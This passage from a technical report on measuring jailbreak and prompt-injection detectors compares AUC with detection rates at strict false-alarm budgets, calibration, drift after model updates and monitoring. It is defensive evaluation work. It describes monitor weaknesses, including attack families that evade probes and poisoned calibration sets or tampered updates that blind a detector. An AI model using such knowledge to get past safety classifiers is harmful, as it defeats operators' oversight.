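 50%     B     B     .     .     A     .     .     .
 35%     .     .     B     B     .     A     .     .
 25%     .     .     .     .     B     .     .     .
 18%     .     .     .     .     .     B     .     .
 13%     .     .     .     .     .     .     *     .
  9%     .     .     .     .     .     .     .     .
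  6%     .     .     .     .     .     .     .     B
  4%     .     .     .     .     .     .     .     .
  3%     .     .     .     .     .     .     .     A
       0.01% 0.03%  0.1%  0.3%   1%    3%   10%   30%  FPR
```

The curves cross at an FPR of about 16%. Any higher FPR is impractical for screening ordinary traffic, but these higher rates make up about five-sixths of the range over which the AUC is computed.

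Neither detector is good enough for a strict safeguard, even with an AUC of 0.95. If the attack and benign scores have equal spread, a TPR of 95% requires an AUC of about 0.9975 at an FPR of 1%, and about 0.9996 at an FPR of 0.1%. Both values would appear as 1.00 in a paper that rounds AUCs to two decimals.

### Measuring only part of the area

One remedy is to measure only the area to the left of a chosen FPR. McClish (1989) developed this measure, called partial AUC, in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*. With a limit of 1%, the largest possible area is 0.01. Detector A's area is about 0.00375 and B's is about 0.0069. Dividing by 0.01 gives the average TPR over FPRs from 0 to 1%, which is 37.5% for A and 69% for B.

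McClish also proposed a rescaled version, in which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With f for the FPR limit:

rescaled area = ½ · (1 + (area − f²/2) / (f − f²/2))

On this scale, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.85. The Python library scikit-learn returns the rescaled version when a user sets a maximum FPR. A reported partial AUC of 0.69 could therefore describe either detector, so a paper needs to state the version as well as the maximum FPR.

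The partial AUC ignores the part of the curve that no operator would use, and it is less noisy than the TPR at a single FPR because it averages over a range. But that range includes FPRs far below the budget, so A scores only 37.5% even though it catches 50% of attacks at the 1% limit. The partial AUC also favors low false-alarm rates over high detection. B has the larger area at every FPR limit below 100%, and the two are equal only at 100%, when the area covers the whole plot. The measure therefore would not show an operator who must catch 95% of attacks that A suits them better. They would need the FPR at that TPR, or the area in a band along the top of the plot.

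### Combining curves with the convex hull

When the harm of each kind of error is uncertain, Provost and Fawcett's method is to draw the convex hull of all the ROC curves on an ordinary plot. The hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the curves from above. A detector whose curve doesn't touch the hull is never the least harmful choice, whatever the base rate and the harm of each kind of error.

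For A and B, the hull follows B up to an FPR of about 12% and a TPR of 89%. It then follows a straight line with a slope of about 0.46 to A's curve, which it joins at an FPR of about 20% and a TPR of 93%. By the cost formula, with 100 attacks per million requests, A becomes the better choice only when a miss is about 22,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Even then, the best point on A's curve blocks a fifth of benign requests, which is a good reason to look for a third detector.

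An operator can reach any point on the straight piece of the hull by sending each request to A or B at random, in the right proportion. At the crossing point, this mixture raises the TPR only from 91.2% to 91.5%. It also lets an attacker send the same prompt again and hope to draw the other detector. Tying the choice to the account instead of the request would prevent this unless the attacker opens a second account.

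With small samples, the hull makes a detector look better than it is, because it connects the best points, which are partly due to chance, and skips the rest. For the ten attacks and ten benign prompts in the report's first example, it raises the area from 0.87 to 0.905 with no change to the detector. A tester who uses the hull to choose a detector should measure the chosen operating point again on new items.

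### When a detector has only a few scores

Ties at the top score limit how low the FPR can go. The lowest achievable FPR can be high for prompted language models that write out a confidence score, because many of them use only a few round values.

A table in *Jailbreak Detection*, a documentation page for OpenAI's Guardrails library, probably shows the effect. The library prompts a language model to classify whether a conversation contains a jailbreak and to give a confidence score from 0 to 1. OpenAI tested four of its models on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks.

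| Model | AUC | Precision at 90% TPR | Precision at 95% TPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 100% |
| gpt-5 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini (the default) | 0.928 | 0.968 | 0.500 | 0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0% |

The default model has a respectable AUC but detects no jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%. The page includes no explanation for this result, and the figures were the same in January and March 2026.

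The precision columns are enough to reconstruct part of the curve. On an evenly split set, a precision of 0.968 at a TPR of 90% means an FPR of about 3%. OpenAI also lists a precision of 0.968 at a TPR of 80%, so both figures probably come from the same threshold. At a TPR of 95%, the precision falls to 0.500, which is what a detector gets by flagging everything. The default model therefore seems to have one useful operating point, with a TPR of at least 90% and an FPR of about 3%, and no other point between that and flagging no conversations. Straight lines through this point would enclose an area of at least 0.935, slightly more than the reported 0.928. Coarse scores, with a little misordering, therefore explain the zero fairly well.

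On this reading, the zero means that no threshold catches any jailbreaks while keeping the FPR at 1% or less, not that the model can't recognise them. The operator could reach a 1% FPR by ignoring two-thirds of the flags at random, which would leave a TPR of about 30%. In the documentation, OpenAI advises raising the threshold to reduce false alarms and adds that smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence estimates are noisier. On this benchmark, raising the threshold can't bring the default model's FPR down to 1% without losing every detection.

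Coarse scores don't explain the results for gpt-5-mini. A precision of 0.832 at a TPR of 95% or more means an FPR of 19% or 20%, and a single point there would give an AUC of at least 0.88. For the AUC to be only 0.813, the benign conversations above that threshold must, on average, have outscored at least three-quarters of the attacks. One possible cause is sorting by confidence alone. The library returns the verdict and the confidence as separate fields, so a model that is sure a conversation is harmless may report a high confidence. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't say how it combined the two fields.

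The near-perfect rows may also be misleading. The attacks came from three public collections, but gpt-4.1 wrote the benign conversations by expanding single prompts into five-turn dialogues. A model could do well by recognising gpt-4.1's style, and gpt-4.1 has the best score in the table.

An operator with a coarse detector can often get finer scores by reading token probabilities instead of asking the model to state its confidence. If the service doesn't provide token probabilities, averaging several runs of the same prompt also breaks up ties, but it takes several times as much compute. Either way, the plot should show the reachable points as separate dots, because a smooth line through them implies settings that don't exist.

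### High areas and low detection in published tests

Two recent studies report both AUC and TPR at 1% FPR, so readers can see how much the two metrics differ on real detectors.

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on four sets that mix jailbreaks with prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions. Their detectors ranged from TF-IDF, a simple method based on word frequencies, to RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two small language models that they retrained as classifiers. They also built a rule-based score for signs of tampering, such as a user's text that imitates a system message, and combined it with RoBERTa. These are some of the averages over three training runs:

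| Test set | Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | DeBERTa | 0.986 | 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | RoBERTa | 0.868 | 44% |
| Standard injection benchmark | RoBERTa | 0.840 | 10% |
| Injections and hard negatives | TF-IDF | 0.923 | 23% |
| Injections and hard negatives | DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35% |
| Injections and hard negatives | RoBERTa | 0.834 | 11% |
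| Injections and hard negatives | RoBERTa with rules | 0.762 | 28% |

RoBERTa's AUC hardly changes across the three unfamiliar sets, but its TPR falls from 44% to about 10%. On the set with hard negatives, adding the rules lowers RoBERTa's AUC but more than doubles its TPR.

The best-known reversal in the table, TF-IDF against DeBERTa, could be due to chance. DeBERTa led by 12 percentage points, but its TPR had a standard deviation of 19 points over only three training runs. The samples are also small for such a strict FPR. On the set with hard negatives, which has 339 benign prompts, a 1% FPR allows three false alarms. The first row uses only 40 benign prompts per run, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 2.5%, and a 1% limit allows none.

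Akinrele and Gowda suspect that most of the gap comes from poor calibration, where scores don't match real probabilities, and they suggest temperature scaling as a possible remedy. They didn't test this, and it can't work for a single detector. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, so the order of the items doesn't change, and neither does the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The detectors in the table rank prompts badly, with a few benign prompts scoring higher than most of the attacks. Calibration can still help an operator who wants one fixed threshold to mean the same thing on different traffic.

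Rescaling can help a detector that merges scores from different models. One of the study's hybrids sent each prompt to one of two classifiers and had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.91, but its TPR at an FPR of 1% was zero on all four sets. If one classifier's scores run higher than the other's, its benign prompts will rank near the top of the merged list. Putting both classifiers' scores on the same scale before merging them would change the order and might raise the TPR at low FPRs.

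The second study concerns models that accept images as well as text. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared their detector with five earlier ones on three models and five types of attack. With 400 safe inputs, an FPR of 1% allowed four false alarms. They report that most of the earlier detectors had very low TPRs at that FPR, often close to zero.

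| Earlier detector | Average AUC, range over the three models | Average TPR at 1% FPR, range |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.49 to 0.58 | 0% to 2% |
| CIDER | 0.42 to 0.62 | 1% to 4% |
| JailGuard | 0.53 to 0.74 | 2% to 21% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.68 to 0.94 | 9% to 50% |
| GradSafe | 0.73 to 0.95 | 41% to 85% |

The near-zero rates for MirrorCheck and CIDER are poor evidence against the AUC, because their AUCs were already close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The last two rows are better evidence. HiddenDetect uses the guarded model's activations, and GradSafe uses its gradients, which measure how the model's output responds to small changes in its weights. Against one attack on the model Qwen2.5-VL, HiddenDetect had the higher AUC, 0.915 to GradSafe's 0.903, but it caught 20.5% of attacks at an FPR of 1% while GradSafe caught 78.2%. Against a different attack, on CogVLM, HiddenDetect had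 an AUC of 0.913 but a TPR of zero.

The researchers' own detector caught at least 99.8% of every type of attack at that FPR. This result also depends partly on the choice of benign inputs. When they replaced the safe inputs with a more varied collection, the detector's average AUC fell from 0.9999 to between 0.968 and 0.982. They don't give a TPR at 1% FPR for this harder set, but their other figures allow a rough guess. For one attack on the model LLaVA, the AUC was 0.971, which means that on average about 12 of the 400 safe inputs (3%) scored higher than an attack. The scores for that attack lie close together, between 0.44 and 0.54, so a threshold that allowed only four false alarms (1%) would probably miss most of them.

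### What the AUC is still good for

An AUC near 0.5 is enough to reject a detector, as with MirrorCheck, while one far below 0.5 means the scores are in the wrong direction. GradSafe had an AUC of 0.056 against one attack on LLaVA, so it nearly always scored the attacks as safer than the safe inputs. Reversing its scores would catch that attack but make GradSafe fail on the others, where its AUCs were between 0.77 and 1.

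The AUC is also steadier in small samples because it uses every pair of items, while the TPR at an FPR of 1% depends on a handful of benign scores. For TF-IDF on the set with hard negatives, the standard deviation across the three runs was about 1 percentage point for the AUC and 9 for the TPR. A developer comparing twenty early versions of a probe on a few hundred prompts may learn more from the AUC, as long as the final choice is based on a larger test at the intended FPR.

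When it is extremely close to 1, the AUC even guarantees something about the corner. If the TPR at an FPR of f is t, the curve can't rise above t to the left of f, and it can't rise above 1 to the right. The area is therefore at most f · t + (1 − f), which gives:

t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/f

An AUC of 0.999 guarantees a TPR of at least 90% at an FPR of 1%, but it guarantees nothing at 0.1%. An AUC of 0.95 gives no guarantee at any FPR up to 5%. Guaranteeing a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 0.1% would require an AUC of at least 0.99995. A tester with enough benign data to establish that figure could read the TPR directly off the curve.

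## Setting the threshold and checking that it holds

The rule for setting a threshold fits on one line. With α for the false-positive budget and C for a calibration set of benign items, the threshold is:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in C

With a false-alarm limit of 0.1% and 100,000 benign prompts, the threshold τ is a score that 100 of the prompts exceed. If many scores tie, the tester uses the lowest threshold that keeps the share of benign prompts flagged within the limit.

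An operator that fixes the false-positive rate first sets the threshold from benign scores alone, so a poor attack collection can't distort it. If the operator fixed the true-positive rate first, it would use a low quantile of the attack scores, and the threshold would depend on which attacks it had collected.

The test has four steps:

1. Set τ on the calibration set.
2. Freeze τ, the detector and, for a probe, the guarded model.
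3. Measure the realized FPR on separate benign items, drawn from the traffic that the detector will screen.
4. Measure the TPR at τ for each attack family.

The threshold should be calibrated on the same unit the operator acts on. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of probes that monitor AI agents, points out that a monitor can have many chances to raise an alarm during one task, so its false-positive rate per step doesn't determine how many tasks it interrupts. An operator that stops whole tasks should calibrate on each task's highest score.

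In that study, two monitors with AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught only 64% and 72% of positives at thresholds set for a 5% FPR. A third benchmark had 23 independent benign tasks for calibration. There were no false alarms there at the chosen threshold, but the study did not count this as a success. By the exact formula given earlier, zero false alarms in 23 tasks is consistent with an FPR of up to 12%.

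A small calibration set makes the threshold imprecise even when nothing else changes. The larger errors come from benign traffic, guarded models or attacks that differ from those in the test. (A safeguard with several classifiers also needs joint thresholds, a matter for the tests of the complete system.)

### Thresholds from tidy prompts on real traffic

*Beyond AUROC* tested whether a threshold set on one kind of benign prompt keeps its FPR on another. It covers four detectors that use a model's internals:

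- MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts
- GradSafe, which compares gradients
- HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations
- a linear probe trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts

The baseline is windowed perplexity, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is to a language model. The researchers ran all five on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

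They first set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. For MTK on Llama 2, the FPR stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 ToxicChat prompts, which come from real users.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, four models | FPR on ToxicChat, Llama 2 | Average TPR on Llama 2, Dolly threshold | Average TPR on Llama 2, ToxicChat threshold |
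|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

A tester who used only Dolly would overstate MTK's performance, reporting a TPR of 96.5% at an FPR of about 5%. On real users' prompts, the Dolly threshold gives the same TPR but an FPR of 23.6%, and changing the threshold to keep the FPR near 5% reduces the TPR to 57.0%.

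With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the excess could be due to chance. The researchers calculated that chance alone could plausibly raise the FPR to about 9%, and 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceed that. They also calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, and the FPR stayed below the FPR with the Dolly threshold. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the 5% budget. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so hidden attacks in the benign data probably don't explain the result.

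The likely reason is that detectors give tidy instructions lower scores than ordinary users' prompts, so a threshold set at the top 5% of Dolly scores is too low. MTK and the linear probe have a further problem because their benign reference prompts include 300 from Dolly. The calibration prompts were different, but they resembled the references unusually closely because they came from the same source.

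A threshold set on either ToxicChat or WildChat produced smaller errors when applied to the other. A new service with no logs could therefore set its first threshold on public prompts from real users, then reset it on its own traffic once it has some. *SpecGuard* (2026), which describes a detector of hidden backdoors in language models, also recommends resetting the threshold on representative traffic rather than training a new detector for each task. The backdoors stood out in every kind of input, but the detector's scores for harmless inputs differed between structured tasks and open-ended summaries, so a threshold from one kind could be badly wrong for another.

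### Detection by attack family

With thresholds from ToxicChat, MTK's FPR was between 3.2% and 5.4% on the four models, close to the budget. The next table gives its AUC and TPR at those thresholds for five of the twelve attack families.

| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added string | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Translation | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
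| Evolved templates | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
| Split requests | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| Collected online | 0.981, 96.3% | 0.982, 93.8% | 0.985, 93.8% | 0.936, 72.5% |
| **Average of all twelve** | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

On Llama 3, MTK has an AUC of 0.918 for the added-string family but catches only one prompt in 500. These figures can both be right because an AUC of 0.918 means that a typical attack outscores about 92% of benign prompts, but an attack must outscore at least 95% of them to be flagged. If the family's scores lie close together, nearly all of them fall just below the threshold.

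The same arithmetic explains why detection on Llama 2 jumps from 11.4% at an FPR of 5.4% to 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. An AUC of 0.942 puts the typical attack in the top 5.8% of benign scores, between those two FPRs. An operator might accept about two more percentage points of false alarms for that gain, but would need to see the curve for this family, not just the AUC, to know the option exists.

An average over families also hides these gaps. MTK's average TPR of 74.2% on Llama 3 is the best of the four, yet it misses almost all prompts from the added-string family. The weak families also differ between models, so a detector's result on one guarded model is a poor guide to its result on another. On Mistral, MTK catches every added-string prompt but misses about nine in ten of the evolved templates, which it mostly catches on other models.

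The other internal detectors have similar gaps between AUC and TPR. Of the 16 detector-model pairs (four internal detectors, including MTK, on four models), 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 20%. Nine pairs still do when the added-string family is excluded, mostly because of translated prompts.

### How the reference examples change the result

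MTK's scores also depend on its reference prompts. At each layer of the model, MTK sorts them by their distance from the new prompt and takes the k nearest benign ones. With mⱼ for the number of harmful reference prompts that lie closer than the j-th benign one, it calculates:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · Σ mⱼ

This is the average rank of those k benign prompts in the sorted list. It equals (k + 1)/2 when no harmful prompt comes between them, and it grows as more harmful prompts do. MTK then scores how unusual the sequence of ranks across the layers is compared with the sequences for benign prompts.

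A prompt can be unusual without being close to harmful prompts. On three of the four models, added-string attacks had fewer harmful prompts among their nearest neighbors than benign requests did. Mistral was the exception, and MTK detected these attacks on that model.

As the section on sample size mentioned, detection of this family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% depending only on which reference prompts were drawn. To find out which reference prompts mattered, the researchers replaced 200 of the 800 harmful ones with prompts shaped like added-string attacks. In a control, they used ordinary harmful prompts from the same source instead. They reset the threshold each time. The first figure in each cell is the TPR on the added-string family, and the second is the average TPR over the other eleven families.

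| Reference prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Control | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| Attack-shaped | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new references raised detection of the family from almost nothing to 100%, while the control did not. But detection of the other families fell by 6 or 7 percentage points, so the average over all twelve families on Llama 3 rose only from about 72% to 75%. On Mistral, the new references reduced detection of the family they were meant to help and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

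Anyone who patches a detector with examples of a new attack should therefore retest it on every attack family. Testing only the new attack would have made the patch look completely successful on Llama 3 and Vicuna.

Small flaws in the reference data also affected the results. Three prompts in the harmful pool contained formatting errors. On Llama 2, the AUC for the added-string family tended to be higher when a random draw included more of these prompts (rank correlation of 0.83 over 50 draws). The errors affected AUC more than TPR at a 5% false-alarm budget.

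The released version of MTK comes with one random seed for each model, which fixes the reference prompts, the attack sample and the detector's randomness. *Beyond AUROC* ranked 50 runs for each model by average AUC, and the released seeds came first on three models and second on Llama 2. If the seeds had been chosen arbitrarily, the chance of all four ranking in the top two would be about one in 400,000. The paper draws no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose them, but recommends publishing results for several draws. In its own test, every draw left at least one sizable family with a TPR below 20%.

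### Detection at a 1% budget

A 5% false-alarm rate is lenient, and detection fell much further when the threshold was set to allow only 1%, again on real users' prompts. These are the ranges across the four models, averaged over the twelve families.

| Detector | AUC | TPR, 5% budget | TPR, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.912 to 0.962 | 55% to 74% | 12.5% to 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.881 to 0.950 | 40% to 71% | 18.8% to 41.6% |
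| GradSafe | 0.786 to 0.947 | 35% to 70% | 17.8% to 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 to 0.930 | 9% to 53% | 0.8% to 26.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.521 to 0.595 | 12% to 25% | 8.5% to 17.1% |

No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. On Llama 2, perplexity had an AUC of 0.574, barely better than guessing, yet it caught 17.1% of attacks, while MTK had an AUC of 0.935 and caught 12.5%. Perplexity is useless against fluent attacks, but on three of the four models it caught every attack that adds strings to the prompt, because those strings look so unlike normal text. The internal detectors caught almost none of these attacks on the same three models. A low AUC over mixed attacks is therefore not always enough reason to reject a detector, which may be excellent against one family of attacks and need little compute to run alongside another detector.

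These results cover only four models, which date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attackers didn't adapt to the detectors, and one who did would probably do better. The researchers had to modify HiddenDetect and ported GradSafe to three of the models themselves, so they warn against reading the table as a ranking. With 500 benign test prompts, a 1% FPR means five false alarms, and the actual rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The researchers trained the probe on only 1,600 prompts, so its 41.6% is weak evidence of how a production probe with far more training data would perform.

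The calibration result is more likely to carry over. It depends on the difference between curated and real prompts, which doesn't go away with a larger model.

### When the guarded model changes

A probe takes its input from the guarded model, so replacing that model can move every score. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on public models, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then swapped in a later version of the model. They kept the probe, the threshold and the test prompts the same. Three of their 18 cases show the range of results. (The approximate FPRs come from the ratios they report.)

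| Update | FPR | TPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 1% → about 0.06% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 1% → about 0.9% | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The FPR at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and at least halved in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. An operator who checked only the AUC after the v0.2 update would have seen no problem, although the probe's detection rate had halved.

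Most of the change comes from a shift in the average and spread of the benign scores. To see why a strict threshold is so sensitive, suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution and an update raises every score, benign or harmful, by one standard deviation. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUC does too.

| FPR before | FPR after | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 5 times |
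| 1% | 9.2% | 9 times |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 times |

The relative error is larger when the false-alarm budget is stricter. Shire and Kim's cases fit this pattern. The false-positive rate (FPR) at least doubled in five cases with thresholds set for a 5% FPR, compared with ten under a stricter budget.

It is harder to say how often this would happen to a company, because eight of the ten increases came from a set in which most updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. An operator would rarely make that change with a working probe already in place. The other set had nine updates, mostly between chat models, and the FPR left the range from half to double in three of them. The prompt format also changed in two of those three. The third was the Mistral v0.2 update, the only case in which the detector became more permissive. All the models tested were open models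 with at most 9 billion parameters.

The repair takes little work. Shire and Kim stored 1,000 benign prompts, ran them through the new model and applied the quantile rule again. In the nine cases where they tried this, the average FPR returned to within 2% of its target. The repair doesn't restore the old detection rate, though. For the Mistral chat model in the first row of the table, the TPR was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

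The stored prompts need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% false-alarm limit, about ten scores lie above the threshold. If someone adds ten harmful prompts that score higher than every benign one, those ten become the only scores above the new threshold, which then sits above all the benign scores. In Shire and Kim's test of this attack, the probe flagged between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts after its threshold was reset.

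Retraining the detector shifts its scores in much the same way. Berlin handles this by refitting a map from raw scores to FPRs at each release, using the new model's scores on benign inputs. A customer who sets blocking at a 0.1% FPR can then keep that setting through every release. On one held-out set, the realized FPRs were within 2.3% of their targets for targets down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%.

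### When the attacks change

Recalibrating the threshold on benign prompts keeps the FPR on target, but new attacks lower the TPR without changing the benign scores. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors at a 1% FPR on one public benchmark, then applied the same thresholds to other kinds of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the attack.

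In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a detector's miss rate changed over ten months of 2023. Their data contain 19,650 benign WildChat prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks, all dated. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as an input classifier on the first month and tested it on the next nine, over which its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then compared this fixed detector with two that they retrained every week, one on new data with correct labels and the other on that week's prompts with labels it had assigned itself.

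| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Last month, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | not given |
| Weekly, its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At an FPR of 1%, the fixed detector trails by less than two percentage points, which is within the uncertainty of ±2 points that the researchers give for it. At 0.1% the gap is about four points, and the fixed detector misses 14 times as many attacks as the retrained ones. (The last column is less certain. If the benign prompts are spread evenly, one month has about 2,000, and an FPR of 0.1% allows two false alarms.)

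A detector can keep up by learning from its own answers when each week's jailbreaks resemble the previous week's closely enough for it to label nearly all of them correctly. The dataset makes this resemblance likely. To build about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues drew ten a day from 76 templates on a jailbreak-sharing website, weighted by popularity, and added a different harmful request to each. The same templates therefore recur for months. Piet and colleagues also left out multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks written for a single request.

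Self-labeling failed when the detector started with too little correctly labeled data. A detector that started with one week of such data and was then retrained weekly on its own labels had a TPR of 97.5% at a 1% FPR, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. The retrained detector couldn't reach an FPR of 0.1%.

The retrained detector also missed most unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data, and it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, counting only prompts that produced harmful answers. Self-labeling can't fix such misses, because the detector would add the missed attacks to its training data as benign examples.

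They built a slower second system for these cases. It takes prompts that drew a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and checks whether the same wording also draws harmful answers to a range of other requests. It caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind and 79% of the other. On the ordinary data it did worse than the retrained detector, catching 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%. They suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who can then label them for the main detector.

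### Why a stable flag rate is not enough

The flag rate is the easiest number to watch in live use, because it needs no labels. But it combines two rates and the base rate:

flag rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

Suppose a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 0.05% receives a million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks. It flags 95 attacks and about 500 benign requests. If a new jailbreak then spreads, tripling the number of attacks to 300 and lowering the TPR to 32%, the detector flags 96 attacks and still about 500 benign requests. The number of flagged requests has barely changed, but the number of missed attacks has risen from 5 to 204.

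Even without that coincidence, the signal is weak. If the TPR fell from 95% to 75% with 100 attacks a day, the daily count would drop by 20, from 595 to 575, but chance alone moves it by about 24. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) makes the same point about the block rate, which stays the same when harmful requests slip past because they look like ordinary passed traffic.

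Adjusting the threshold to hold the flag rate steady is worse than only monitoring that rate. Shire and Kim tested this adjustment after a model update, resetting the threshold to flag the same share of live traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic at the same time as the update, the TPR fell to between 21% and 32%, because the extra attacks raised the threshold needed to keep the flagged share constant.

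A more sensitive alarm compares the whole distribution of scores with a stored reference. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that uses the last 100 or 200 scores. It detected 87% of the simulated changes, and with the shorter window it took about 40 prompts on average to do so. However, the simulations mostly replaced benign prompts with harmful ones, a far bigger change than a real attack would cause. False alarms also became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the alarm on similar traffic. An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, and the detector may still be as accurate as before.

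Sandoval and Topcu's label-free alarm uses a second set of probes to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. In a test with Llama Guard 3, they gradually increased the share of prompts and answers from unfamiliar categories of harm. The alarm went off for all ten categories, at a median share of 11.5%. If attacks made up 0.01% of traffic, their share would have to rise more than a thousandfold to reach that level. Label-free alarms can detect a large increase in attacks or a change in ordinary use, but not a few dangerous requests.

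### A monitoring procedure

The operator has to check the FPR and TPR separately because they can worsen for different reasons. The FPR is easy to track in live traffic. Since nearly all requests are benign, dividing the number of flags that reviewers judge false by the total number of requests gives a good estimate. To check the TPR, the operator has to run known attacks through the system on a schedule and search for unknown ones.

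For each request, or for a random sample if storage is a problem, the log should contain:

- the raw score, not only the verdict
- the threshold and the versions of the detector, the guarded model and the prompt format
- the action that followed, with the model's own refusals marked separately
- the reviewer's judgment, if there was one
- any failure of the detector to return a valid score

The last item guards against a fault that is easy to overlook. Leong found that reasoning models used as detectors can use up a tight output limit before giving an answer, and the software then records a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 needed a higher limit for harmful prompts with an added string than for simple benign ones, so a check on benign prompts could pass while the detector failed on attacks.

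The operator should also keep two sets of prompts out of training, one of benign prompts from its own traffic and one of attacks from every family it knows. It should measure again after certain events.

| Trigger | What to measure | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| New guarded model, system prompt or prompt format | FPR on the stored benign set, TPR on each stored family | Reset the threshold before release, retrain if the TPR is still too low |
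| Retrained detector | The same | The same |
| New product, language or group of customers | FPR on fresh traffic from that source | Recalibrate on the new mix of traffic |
| False alarms in reviewed traffic above the budget | FPR by topic and by user group | Recalibrate, or retrain on the topics that cause the errors |
| A new jailbreak from red-teamers, users or analysts | TPR on varied examples of it | Retrain, then test every family again |
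| An alarm on the score distribution | Labels for a sample of recent requests | Depends on what the labels show |

The benign set has to be large enough to detect a change in the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, 10,000 benign prompts give about 10 flags. A trigger at 20 flags would be reached by chance only 0.3% of the time, but it would detect a doubling of the FPR only about half the time. With 50,000 prompts and a trigger at 75 flags, the operator would detect a doubling more than 99% of the time.

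The stored attacks can reveal damage that no benign prompt would. Shire and Kim simulated a hostile supplier who tampers with a model update to make the probe miss one category of harm. For one of three categories, the tampering succeeded in three of five attempts, while the AUC and the estimated FPR looked normal. A set of 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts for each category exposed all of these cases. Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack, and it covers only the categories in the set.

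Testing on stored attacks can't show whether the detector will catch jailbreaks developed later. The operator also needs to do new red-teaming and review unflagged traffic (as described in the section on sample size) on a fixed schedule, not only after an alarm.

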